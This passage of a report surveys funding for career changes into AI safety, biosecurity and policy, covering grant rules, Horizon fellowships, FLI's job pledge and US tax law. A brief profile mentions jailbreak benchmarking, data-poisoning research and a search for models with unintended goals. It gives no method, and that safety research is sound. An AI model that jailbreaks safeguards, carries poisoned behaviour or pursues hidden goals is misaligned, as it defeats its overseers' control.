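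Coefficient Giving publishes no comparable schedule for CDTF, only rules on reporting income and enrolment. The LTFF expected grantees to work full-time and about as hard as they would at an organisation, but gave them little supervision. One of Habryka's reasons for not matching industry pay was that generous, lightly supervised grants might attract people who hoped to get away with doing little.

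Weekly reporting deals with that risk more directly than a lower stipend does. It also helps newcomers who are stuck, because BlueDot uses the same conversations to give advice and can introduce recipients to people in the field. But it takes staff time. If staff spend fifteen minutes on each update, a six-month grant takes six and a half hours, not counting calls, and 84 such grants take about 550 hours. To notice problems sooner, BlueDot has given up some of the saving in staff time that made scholarships attractive to Zabel.

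The rules on part-time work also differ. Robi Rahman received a CDTF grant for four months of part-time study and internships while finishing a master's in data science at Harvard. He built a program to identify endangered animals for a conservation charity, then worked part-time on Stanford's annual report on the state of AI. BlueDot bans side jobs, so it would probably have rejected this arrangement.

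All three funders give people some freedom to change their plans. Bryce Cai, a chemist and start-up founder, received CDTF money for three to six months of retraining in technical AI safety. He planned to work through introductory projects on topics such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Then SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, so he dropped the plan and used the grant period to build a test of how well AI agents can design proteins with biological software. If the funder had insisted on the original plan, he would have had to turn down the more useful opportunity.

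BlueDot's grant agreement rules out any employment relationship, so recipients must find out for themselves how their country taxes the grant. They may need to budget for tax as well as living costs.

### If a job comes early

A transition grant succeeds when the recipient gets a suitable job, which may happen long before the money runs out. BlueDot requires recipients to tell it if they find a full-time role, and they return any unspent money. If the engineer in the example started a new job after four months and had spent the stipend evenly, about $18,200 of the $54,600 would go back to BlueDot, which would cover most of another grant at its $20,000 minimum.

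A recipient who returns the balance loses little, because a salary replaces the stipend. If people could keep it, some would be paid twice for the same months. A strict refund rule could hurt somebody who had signed a six-month lease or paid for a course in advance, but BlueDot asks only for funds that remain. People who expect to finish early have a reason to spend sooner, though a budget agreed beforehand limits how much they can spend this way.

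Coefficient Giving's published terms contain no automatic refund rule. It has the right to adjust a CDTF grant after a recipient reports new income, so it can treat a small paid project differently from a full-time job.

In the LTFF's next report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a grant of $40,680 to Gabriel Mukobi for nine months of tuition on a master's in computer science at Stanford. He reported that the money let him spend time on coursework and research instead of part-time jobs. He finished in March 2024 rather than June and didn't need the whole sum. Another applicant, who wanted to study the security of new biotechnology, found other money for most of the year while the LTFF was considering the request, and then asked only for the difference. The fund paid $17,000.

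Both cases depended on recipients telling the fund about their circumstances. A funder that gives small grants to hundreds of people can't easily check their bank accounts, but it can make it easy for them to be honest by asking at set times. BlueDot does this incidentally through its weekly updates.

### From Microsoft to the AI Security Institute

One of these grants was part of Alexandra Souly's longer move out of software engineering. According to MATS's *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*, she had studied mathematics at Cambridge and was working on cloud automation when BlueDot's course convinced her that AI safety was urgent.

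The CDTF grant let her resign without worrying about supporting herself, and it paid for a summer of study that prepared her to get more from her master's degree. At University College London, she worked with doctoral students on how several AI systems learn to cooperate. She co-wrote a workshop paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and contributed to a benchmark that became well known in the field.

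As an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, she first researched how AI systems can learn what people value, then switched to the safety of language models. While there, she helped write StrongREJECT, an early and still widely used benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

She joined the safeguards team, now called the Red Team, at the AI Security Institute. In about two years there, she has built internal tests, helped examine leading models before release, and worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. She now looks for signs that leading models have goals their developers did not intend.

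CDTF paid for the beginning of this path. Her collaborators in London, her internship and her employer also helped, and she was already a strong candidate because of her mathematics degree and years at Microsoft. Coefficient Giving hasn't published the size of her grant. Her case shows how a grant can work, but we can't tell from it how often grants work this well, because Coefficient Giving chose it as one of four stories and doesn't list the programme's recipients.

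A BlueDot course persuaded her to change careers, but under BlueDot's current rules she would have had to argue for an exception to get her master's funded. The degree gave her research collaborators and a publication before she looked for a job in the field. Six months of independent study might have got her a job sooner, but she would have had to find collaborators herself.

### What replaced the LTFF

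EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the successor to the LTFF, offers grants to individuals and organisations for researchers' training as well as for projects. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The fund accepts applications at any time.

EA Funds believes the field already has many ways to develop people, including courses, fellowships and retraining grants, but does too little to help new organisations start, so people who only want to study are not its main target. It expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve a great deal. An applicant with an idea for a project probably has a better chance than one who wants six months to read.

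The fund also started with only about $0.9 million, enough for 90 grants of $10,000 or six of $150,000, and was seeking more donations at its launch. It hasn't promised a response time and has warned applicants to expect delays in the first few months. EA Funds plans to publish figures in quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026.

Habryka has started Lightcone Commons, where several donors decide on applications together. Individuals can apply. Evaluators rank the projects, each donor chooses which evaluators to rely on, and donors who like the same project share its cost. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* puts the first round at $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. The LTFF's managers planned to distribute most of their remaining money through Lightcone Commons, and they transferred pending applications if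 the applicants had agreed to let other funders see them.

The managers left partly because grants like these were difficult to make. The LTFF's outgoing lead listed grants to individuals among those that could be legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Such grants could take far more time than their size would suggest, and he avoided some that he wanted to make. EA Funds says it is improving its procedures.

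The change is worst for people in biosecurity. The LTFF gave Chloe Lee $25,000 to study new biosecurity policies and another applicant $85,000 for a year's work on detecting genetic engineering in pathogens. The Transformative AI Fund will support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. CDTF and BlueDot's Career Transition Grants remain open to people who want to work on biological risks more generally.

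## Scholarships and paid placements in biosecurity and policy

Six months of independent study gets a would-be AI researcher further than it gets somebody who wants to regulate laboratories or draft laws. A software engineer with some savings and a rented computer can learn a good deal of machine learning at home. Laboratory work, such as handling dangerous pathogens, requires proper facilities and a supervisor, and many jobs in public health and law require a particular degree. Some government jobs also require a security clearance, which people in the United States can't apply for on their own because an agency or contractor has to sponsor the application.

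Employers are also wary of newcomers to policy. Remco Zwetsloot helped recruit staff in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that many candidates knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. Hiring a policy specialist and teaching them the basics of AI was often easier. He added that government hiring managers and AI engineers have such different backgrounds that people with shared interests often never find each other.

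Funders can pay for the degree or internship that employers look for, or they can pay a newcomer's salary so that an office can try someone out without using its own budget. Biosecurity funders have mostly paid for study and training, while the main US policy programme pays salaries.

### The Open Philanthropy Biosecurity Scholarships

Open Philanthropy supported its first five biosecurity scholars in 2018 with about $570,000 over three years, or $38,000 per person per year. The scholars listed in Good Ventures' *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* include Cassidy Nelson, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Noga Aharony, who interned at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

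The programme was for people early in their careers who were mainly interested in extraordinarily large biological disasters and their possible effects on the very long-run future. Under the terms in Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity Scholarships*, master's and doctoral students could receive tuition and a stipend for living costs and travel. The degree didn't have to be about catastrophic risk if the applicant could explain how it led to a relevant job. Students already enrolled had to make a compelling case that more money would help them do relevant work. Other applicants could request funding for an internship at a think tank, a summer in an academic laboratory, or research that might lead to a new biosecurity organisation.

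Judging by the published awards, spending peaked in January 2022, when Open Philanthropy made awards of $2.43 million (Good Ventures, *Open Philanthropy Biosecurity Scholarships (2022)*) and $986,000 (Good Ventures, *Early-Career Funding for GCBRs*). Its 2023 awards were much smaller, at about $352,000 in scholarships and another $520,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Biosecurity Fellowships*). With a further round, which Open Philanthropy reported as about $2.14 million, these awards total roughly $7.0 million.

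The last deadline for the scholarships was 11 October 2022. Coefficient Giving's general programme for individuals, CDTF, has since replaced them. Applying is now easier because there is no yearly deadline and the proposal and personal statement are half as long. But outsiders can no longer see how much goes to biosecurity, because those grants are now part of CDTF's total. None of the four recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles set out to work on biological risks. The closest is Bryce Cai, who ended up at SecureBio by chance. Coefficient Giving has said that it may separate the scholarship from CDTF again.

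### Fellowships for health security professionals

The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, run by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is older than any of these scholarships. It is part-time and lasts a year. Fellows attend three workshops of several days each, meet senior people in the field, and join a network of more than 300 alumni. This suits a working doctor or official who needs contacts more than a degree.

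| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 228 | 30 | 13% |
| 2024 | about 350 | 30 | about 9% |
| 2025 | over 300 | 31 | about 10% |
| 2026 | over 270 | 25 | about 9% |

The 2022 figures come from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2022), published the year the fellowship opened to nearly all countries. The Center called the 2024 applicant pool the largest in the programme's history. Applications fell for the 2025 class and again for 2026, but the fellowship remains about as hard to get into. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 September 2026, and the Center plans to name the new class by the end of December.

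The same centre also runs a Health Security Scholars programme, which pays early-career professionals to work on health security policy. Open Philanthropy gave it $86,981 in June 2024, after an earlier grant in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *John Hopkins Center for Health Security*. Brown University's Pandemic Center chose eight people for a fellowship it launched in 2024 for rising African specialists. Brown Pandemic Center's *Biosecurity Game Changers Fellowship* describes placements in global organisations, with partners that include the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced a group of policy fellows who are working on biosecurity protections and on how the government should test AI models.

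These programmes train people but rarely pay for years of study, so students who need tuition money still depend on a few funders. The LTFF was one, but its successor supports biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, a limit that EA Funds has set "for now". That would allow an application to test whether a chatbot can help a terrorist grow a virus, but probably not one to study air filters.

Coefficient Giving funds most of the opportunities still open to individuals. In spring 2026 its biosecurity team invited proposals for preventing engineered biological threats and responding to them. Anyone, including people working alone, could apply by 11 May with a form of at most 500 words. Coefficient Giving directed people who wanted to move into biosecurity but had no particular project to CDTF instead. BlueDot's transition grants are the main alternative for people who don't need a degree.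 Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team has a far larger budget than in 2024, so rejection by this one funder is a bigger risk for a student than a shortage of money.

### From policy scholarships to paid jobs

Open Philanthropy also used to run a scholarship that funded study and training for people who wanted to pursue or explore careers in AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser was responsible for the grants. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* reproduces a notice from Open Philanthropy that gives no total, because some applicants were still waiting to hear from graduate schools. At least one recipient returned $700 in September 2020, so the scholarship had begun by then. CDTF now pays for the same kinds of study.

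A degree does not give graduates experience in government. Zwetsloot had tried to advise technical people who wanted to move into policy, but found few programmes to send them to. He started one with Open Philanthropy's help, and it became the Horizon Fellowship. It places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in US government offices and think tanks.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had 27 fellows in its class of 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 people since 2022 and was training another 35.

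Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator, a virtual programme from September to May for people who need less than a full-time placement. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026), it suits final-year students looking for a first job, professors who want to do policy work alongside their research, and professionals who need support for three to twelve months while they change careers. In 2025 the Horizon Institute for Public Service offered participants up to $50,000 in support, but did not fund tuition or any work for lobbying or campaign groups.

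For a shorter trial, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) brings researchers to Washington for three months. Its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers $21,000, a desk and help with travel. People who already work in a government office may be able to join part-time on a proportionate salary.

### How a Horizon placement works

Applications for Horizon's 2027 fellowship closed on 30 August 2026, according to the call reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants chose the executive branch, Congress or think tank track and answered written questions. Horizon then selected fellows through interviews, references and a short paid work test. It planned to make most offers by the end of November.

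Training runs online and part-time from January to March, so fellows can keep their current jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. At the end they spend a weekend in Washington with dozens of people who work on technology policy.

In April and May fellows look for a host. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Hosts choose the fellows they want, and most fellows get more than one offer. Horizon reports that nearly everyone finds a place. In the previous year's call, reprinted by Opportunity Desk (2025), it gave the figure as 100 per cent. A fellow who completes the training but finds no host would presumably have no salary, since Horizon starts paying only when the placement begins.

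Most placements start in the summer. Junior fellows go only to think tanks and stay for six months, while the others stay for a year and may be able to renew for a second. Horizon pays the salary and benefits throughout, but the host supervises the fellow and assigns their work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a non-profit pay people who work in government.

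Base salaries have risen since the early classes:

| Level | Late 2023 | 2026 class | 2027 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $70,000 | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $113,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | none | none | $190,000 or more |

In 2027 each fellow also gets $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A mid-level fellow therefore costs up to $153,000 for the first year and about $300,000 for two, well above the average of $217,000 Open Philanthropy paid per PhD fellow. This comparison makes the doctorate look like slightly better value than it is, because a Horizon fellow works full-time for the money. At the mid-level rate, a class of 35 would cost about $5.4 million a year. Open Philanthropy's reported grants for individuals' career plans averaged less than half that amount a year from 2022 to 2024.

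Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon shouldn't pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Horizon has since raised pay for mid-level fellows by 24 per cent, including 15 per cent between the last two classes. Unless government salaries have risen as fast, these fellows now face a bigger pay cut if they stay on after the fellowship.

In the summer of 2026 Horizon added a faster route, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for experienced specialists who needed less preparation. It recruited them for executive branch offices dealing with AI security. The usual process takes ten months, which is too long for an office facing an urgent problem. Applications closed on 22 July, and Opportunity Desk reported that placements would begin as soon as possible.

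### The dispute over donor-paid staff

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) described the funding as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Critics feared that the fellows would shift policymakers' attention from the harm AI was already doing to its long-term risks.

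Zwetsloot gave Horizon's answer in his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month. He said Horizon's relationship with Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the beginning. He also said Horizon took no positions on policy, let fellows and hosts decide on the work, and refused money from donors who wanted to influence particular policies. Fellows had worked on subjects as varied as biotechnology research in Russia and auditing AI tools for fairness.

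Horizon was initially less separate from its funder than his answer might suggest. Zwetsloot had no experience running a non-profit and no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. He says he ran it independently even then. Horizon later became a separate organisation with several donors, as planned.

It is hard to tell how widely Horizon's funding is spread across independent donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 organisations between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another 46 per cent came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on other donors' money. Unless Horizon names those donors, outsiders can't work out how much of the total came from people who share Good Ventures'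 views. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon doesn't accept government or corporate funding.

The dispute returned in November 2025, when the Washington Examiner published its investigation. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. Think tanks as different as the Heritage Foundation and RAND had also taken fellows. These placements make it hard to call Horizon a tool of one party, but they don't show whether it promotes a particular view of AI.

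The Examiner's main evidence concerned limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon, one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow while his office was drafting letters about the chipmaker Nvidia. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

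Without that answer, the case is only suggestive. A senator who is already worried about Chinese chips has good reason to choose a fellow who understands them, so the senator's views may have led to the fellow's placement. National security hawks also support these controls for their own reasons. A better test would be whether the positions of offices that hosted fellows diverged from those of similar offices that wanted one and didn't get one.

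Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He also described them as staff whom the AI industry had put into Congress. That description is inaccurate, since Horizon doesn't accept corporate money, although some fellows have come straight from large AI companies. Zwetsloot thinks former employees can be among those companies' sharper critics. But Stretton's point about conflicts of interest still applies to a foundation, because Open Philanthropy had views on how governments should handle AI and gave grants to promote them.

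Horizon told the Examiner that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum, and it says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A person close to the institute added that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism or export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation. This is a good answer to the charge that donors tell fellows what to think, but donors still have a subtler influence. Because an office can get an AI specialist free through Horizon but may have to pay for a specialist in housing or pensions, donors affect which subjects government has the staff to pursue, even if they never speak to a fellow. The hosts limit this influence, since they interview candidates, assign the work and can decline to take anyone. Fellows who hope to stay on also have more reason to please the office than the donor.

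By the autumn of 2026, critics had shifted their focus from the fellows to the movement behind some of their funding. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of attacks by Trump administration officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of trying to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology dangerous. A report by the Bull Moose Project, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, put Coefficient Giving at the centre of a donor network that had spent $5.9 billion. That is several times what Coefficient Giving has committed to AI since 2024, so the total must include other causes or donors.

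This hostility could make Horizon fellows harder to place in the executive branch, but Horizon was still recruiting for placements there in the summer of 2026. Its call for the 2027 class listed the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, among the places where former fellows now work. The fellows who start next summer will be the first to look for hosts since the September attacks.

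Congress could reduce its dependence on donors by hiring its own specialists. In October 2026 Veronica Irwin reported in the newsletter *Transformer* that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Most technical knowledge came from committee staff. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit an AI fellow directly to his office, and Irwin expected other members to follow. Zwetsloot would probably welcome that, since he said in 2023 that fellowships were too small to meet the need and that government should have this expertise permanently on staff.

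## Eligibility rules and whom they let in or keep out

Funders' rules exclude some people who would do well in these programmes before a selection panel considers them. Funders limit the subjects they support and ask about applicants' other income, and BlueDot can't send money to certain countries. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also places a condition on its fellows' later jobs. US tax law makes it harder for many donors to give money to an individual than to an organisation.

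### Subject

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offers technical fellowships for research on existential catastrophes, which it defines as those that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. A fellow might find ways to measure the properties that make an AI system more dangerous, design systems with no incentive to deceive their overseers, or protect advanced systems from cyberattack. FLI will also support a student who argues that the field's existing lists of problems are misguided.

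Whether a project qualifies often depends on its purpose. Interpretability research counts only to the extent that it helps show whether a system could cause a catastrophe in unfamiliar situations. Work on preventing discrimination by systems that predict reoffending doesn't automatically count, although FLI calls such work valuable. A student of algorithmic fairness could still qualify with a coherent plan for applying the same methods to existential risk. Someone who already knows the AI safety literature will find that plan easier to write than an outsider with equally useful methods. Anyone short of money also has a reason to relabel a project to fit the rules.

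FLI is more relaxed about what it lists as results of the fellowship. The list includes papers on political bias in language models and on how countries moderate online content, from the lab of Zhijing Jin, a former fellow who is now an assistant professor in Toronto. Neither topic is obviously about existential risk. But the papers appeared about three years after FLI selected her, so they don't show that FLI would have accepted the same topics in an application.

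For CDTF, the applicant's intended career matters more than the topic of study. Coefficient Giving asks how the degree or period of study would lead to work that reduces global catastrophic risk or otherwise improves the long-term future. In 2025 Open Philanthropy defined improving the long-term future as affecting the course of civilisation over millions of years or more. Its examples of suitable applicants then included someone who wanted to attend journalism school. Coefficient Giving's current list omits this example, but its rules don't exclude journalism.

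BlueDot funds only work that could plausibly reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI or biological threats. A plan to work on preventing nuclear war could therefore fit CDTF's terms but not BlueDot's.

### Other sources of money

Coefficient Giving may turn down a promising CDTF applicant who has equivalent support elsewhere. This is an additionality test, a rule that a grant must change what the applicant can do. If a university already planned to pay a student $40,000 a year with no conditions, a CDTF grant of the same size would mostly save the university money.

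American universities commonly pay doctoral students in the sciences a stipend, whereas master's and law students usually have to find their own money. If Coefficient Giving applies its rule consistently, it will therefore turn down more applicants for science doctorates than for master's degrees.

Under Coefficient Giving's terms, applicants could lose the grant if they win a scholarship elsewhere, which gives them a reason not to look hard for other funding. Recipients must report new income, but they don't have to report scholarships they chose not to apply for. The published terms also don't explain how Coefficient Giving treats savings. Suppose an engineer with $100,000 in the bank and a recent graduate with nothing both want six months to retrain. Rejecting the engineer would penalise her for having saved, but funding her might mean paying for retraining she would have done anyway.

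BlueDot Impact asks applicants to show what a grant would change, such as letting them start sooner or take a more ambitious path. This test is looser than requiring them to show that they couldn't change careers without the money. An engineer with savings could truthfully say that a grant would let her start six months earlier. At BlueDot's average grant of about $63,000, that extra work would cost the equivalent of $126,000 a year. BlueDot can help more people this way, but it may be paying a lot for a small change in some cases.

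FLI applied an additionality test only to people who had already started a doctorate. The Cooperative AI Foundation is more open to students with other funding. For example, it chose a fellow who already had support from the US National Science Foundation.

### Career stage

CDTF was known as the "early-career funding program" until Open Philanthropy opened it to people at any career stage. One of Coefficient Giving's examples is an experienced management consultant who wants three months to look for relevant work. Open Philanthropy didn't explain the change, but it makes sense for a funder that expects advanced AI soon, because an experienced person may need months of preparation where a student needs years.

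Older applicants still face practical obstacles. Somebody with a mortgage and children gives up more by leaving a job than a new graduate does, and BlueDot doesn't let grant recipients hold even a part-time role. A doctor who wanted to work one clinic day a week to maintain her skills would have to give up either the clinic day or the grant.

CDTF particularly wants people who have engaged deeply with questions about global catastrophic risk or the long-term future. A 22-year-old who has spent three years in a university AI safety group may meet that description better than a hospital manager who became worried about AI last month. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, an EA Forum post, recommends almost the reverse order for newcomers, motivating them first and letting them learn about the field's rival camps later. That approach would suit the manager, but a funder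 would have less evidence that her interest will last.

### Country

CDTF is open to applicants in any country. In 2025 Open Philanthropy added in a footnote that it might decline to make an award if it couldn't comply with local laws. Coefficient Giving's current terms omit this caveat, but the funder presumably still has to obey those laws.

BlueDot lists 23 countries and territories to which it cannot send money. They include India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's population, as well as Russia, Iran, Venezuela and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. BlueDot does not explain why each country is listed. Sanctions may be the reason for some, since BlueDot refuses any payment that would breach them, but India is not under broad international sanctions. Both India and China regulate money from foreign charities, so BlueDot may have decided that complying would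 be too difficult or uncertain.

The restriction depends on where the money is sent, whatever the applicant's citizenship. An Indian citizen who lives in London and has a British bank account can probably apply, while a British citizen living in Bengaluru probably can't receive a grant there. BlueDot tells people who are unsure to contact it first. Moving abroad just to receive a grant would be expensive for an engineer in India and might require a visa that depends on having a job.

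FLI and the Cooperative AI Foundation impose few formal limits on location. FLI's postdoctoral award had no geographic limits on applicants or host universities, according to Harvard FAS's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. But applicants needed a mentor at the host institution, normally a professor, who would commit in writing to supporting their existential safety research. Few universities have many professors who work on that subject, so the mentor requirement can exclude people despite the lack of geographic limits.

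Tuition can exclude people too. According to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, the foundation accepted students of any nationality at any accredited university but didn't cover tuition in that round. This makes little difference to students whose departments waive their fees, but a student charged full international fees would need another funder before the award was of much use.

### The pledge about later jobs

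Every new Buterin fellow, doctoral or postdoctoral, must agree to donate half their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, if they take a job at certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship. The money goes to a charity that both the fellow and FLI accept. The rule applies to any company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can) or superintelligence and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

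FLI says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A student who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it, or choose research topics its staff will like. FLI also considers a move to one of these companies harmful to humanity overall, even if the fellow joins a safety team. Fellows must confirm that they know this is FLI's view, but they don't have to share it.

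A former fellow who earned $400,000 a year would give away $200,000 and keep $200,000 before tax, five times FLI's doctoral stipend. Tax rules on charitable gifts could make the pledge cost the fellow more. The pledge therefore weakens the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because the job would still pay well and the fellow would keep half of any shares.

The two-year limit applies to when the fellow takes the job, and the terms give no date on which the donations stop. Under a literal reading, a fellow who joined OpenAI 23 months after the fellowship would have to give away half their pay for as long as they stayed, while one who joined after 25 months would owe nothing. FLI may intend the donations to end after two years.

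The pledge has attracted little public argument, and FLI has published no detailed defence of it, although there is a serious case against it. People who want to make advanced AI safer disagree about whether to work inside the companies that build it. Supporters point out that staff can study the most capable models and influence how the company trains and releases them. If a fellow turns down a safety job because of the pledge, the company may hire someone who cares less about the risks. Opponents think safety teams make a dangerous race look responsible and help the companies move faster.

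Even someone who agrees with FLI in that dispute might question the pledge's design. A fellow who joins a company gives up the same share of pay whether they work on safety or on making models more powerful, so once they have decided to join, the pledge gives them no financial reason to choose safety. The pledge is also harder on people with debts or relatives to support. Students from wealthy families can more easily afford to sign it and keep their options open.

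FLI does benefit from the pledge. It may have spent more than $250,000 on a doctoral fellow, and if a company hires that person immediately, the pledge lets another charity recover some of the value of training that a charity paid for. FLI must agree to the choice of charity, however, and the wording doesn't exclude FLI itself or organisations it supports.

CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that Buterin, for whom the fellowships are named, has since said his donation didn't mean that he agreed with FLI's current political stance. He also warned that large political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a worldwide backlash. He was not discussing the pledge, but FLI uses a company's support for strong regulation as one of its two tests, so Buterin might judge companies differently.

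The terms of the Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* contain no such pledge. These awards support research on reducing the risks of AI competition between the two countries, for instance by applying lessons from cooperation on nuclear safety. Under the published terms, a fellow could join an AI company's policy team without donating anything, although policy staff can face the same conflict of interest as engineers.

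### US law on grants to individuals

American donors often give through a private foundation, a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company. A private foundation owes tax on a grant to an individual for travel or study unless the foundation and the grant meet conditions listed in *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, a guide from the US tax authority, the IRS. The foundation must choose recipients objectively and without discrimination, under a procedure the IRS has approved in advance. The grant must also either be a scholarship for study at an educational institution or help the recipient produce a report or improve a scientific or similar skill. A doctorate fits the first description, and six months of independent research could fit the second.

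These rules encourage open competitions. The foundation must select from a group broad and large enough to count as a charitable class, using criteria related to the grant's purpose. Those who select recipients must not stand to gain from the choice. The IRS has ruled, for example, that scholarships giving preference to the founder's relatives fail the test. AI safety is a small field where grantmakers know many applicants, so foundations need to take particular care to keep private interests out of selection.

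To get approval, a foundation must also show that it will supervise recipients and that they are likely to do what the money is for. A foundation that uses much the same procedure for all its programmes doesn't need separate approval for each one. If a foundation submits a proper request and hears nothing for 45 days, it can treat its procedure as approved until the IRS objects.

After a late objection, a foundation can pay the remaining instalments of a fixed grant without tax, but it owes tax if it renews a grant. A foundation relying on the 45-day rule would therefore take less legal risk with one five-year award than with five one-year awards, even though yearly renewal makes it easier for students to leave.

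A foundation can avoid the rules on grants to individuals by funding an organisation that chooses the recipients itself. If it gives a training charity $1 million for career grants and the charity really makes the selection, the foundation has made one grant to an organisation. But if the foundation sends a list of twenty people for the charity to pay, the IRS can treat the payments as the foundation's own grants to individuals. This may be another reason donors support so many people through bodies such as MATS and Horizon, and it gives foundations a legal reason to stay out of those bodies' selection decisions.

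The law is stricter for a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity owes a 20 per cent tax on any payment from the account to an individual (EY, 2023), so a $60,000 career grant would cost it another $12,000. Managers who agree to the payment can also owe tax, up to a combined $10,000 per payment (statute reproduced by OpenJurist).

The Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* advises that donor-advised funds cannot award scholarships, and a cheque made out to a university can fall under the ban too. In November 2023 the US Treasury and the IRS proposed rules that would, among other things, set out which scholarship funds don't count as donor-advised funds. The council's *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* still described these rules as a proposal in May 2026.

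Donors with such accounts therefore need an intermediary, and the LTFF was one. It belonged to Effective Ventures, a charity with many donors, so the advance-approval rule for private foundations probably didn't apply to it. But a charity that pays one person's rent must still show that the grant serves the public. At its lawyers' request, the LTFF added its eligibility criteria to the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues.

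The Long-Term Future Fund's criteria excluded hardly anyone by career stage, covering beginners, people considering a career change and people with several years' experience. All applicants had to show they had the skills for the proposed work or study, though an especially good application could be enough evidence. Applicants with a promising project didn't have to share the fund's aim of improving the long-term future, but those who wanted money for their own development had to show a strong interest in a priority such as biosecurity or AI risk.

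The lawyers also asked for a note on grants for study. In it, the LTFF's charitable purposes include encouraging qualified people to think about global catastrophic risks and look for solutions. By that reasoning, a recipient who learned a great deal and then returned to their old job could still have used the grant for its charitable purpose, though donors who wanted to add researchers to the field would be less satisfied.

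### Four applicants

The following applicants are invented. The engineer lives in India and wants six months away from work to study AI safety. The funded student is doing a machine learning doctorate in the United States and has a full stipend with no teaching duties or restrictions on topic. The fairness student has applied to doctoral programs to study bias in software used by courts. The biologist is 45, works for a drug company and wants a year to retrain in detecting engineered pathogens. FLI's column uses the rules from its last round, since its fellowships are on hold.

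| Applicant | CDTF | BlueDot career transition grant | FLI PhD fellowship | Cooperative AI PhD fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in India | Eligible | Cannot receive money in India | Not a doctoral applicant | Not a doctoral applicant |
| Funded US student | Likely refusal, because of equivalent funding | Likely refusal, because it rarely funds degrees | Ineligible if the existing funding covers safety research | Eligible if the research is on cooperative AI |
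| Fairness student | Needs a career plan linked to long-term or catastrophic risk | Likely refusal, because of degree and subject | Needs a coherent plan linked to existential risk | Eligible only if the research is on cooperative AI |
| Mid-career biologist | Eligible | Eligible if she stops other work | Wrong subject | Wrong subject |

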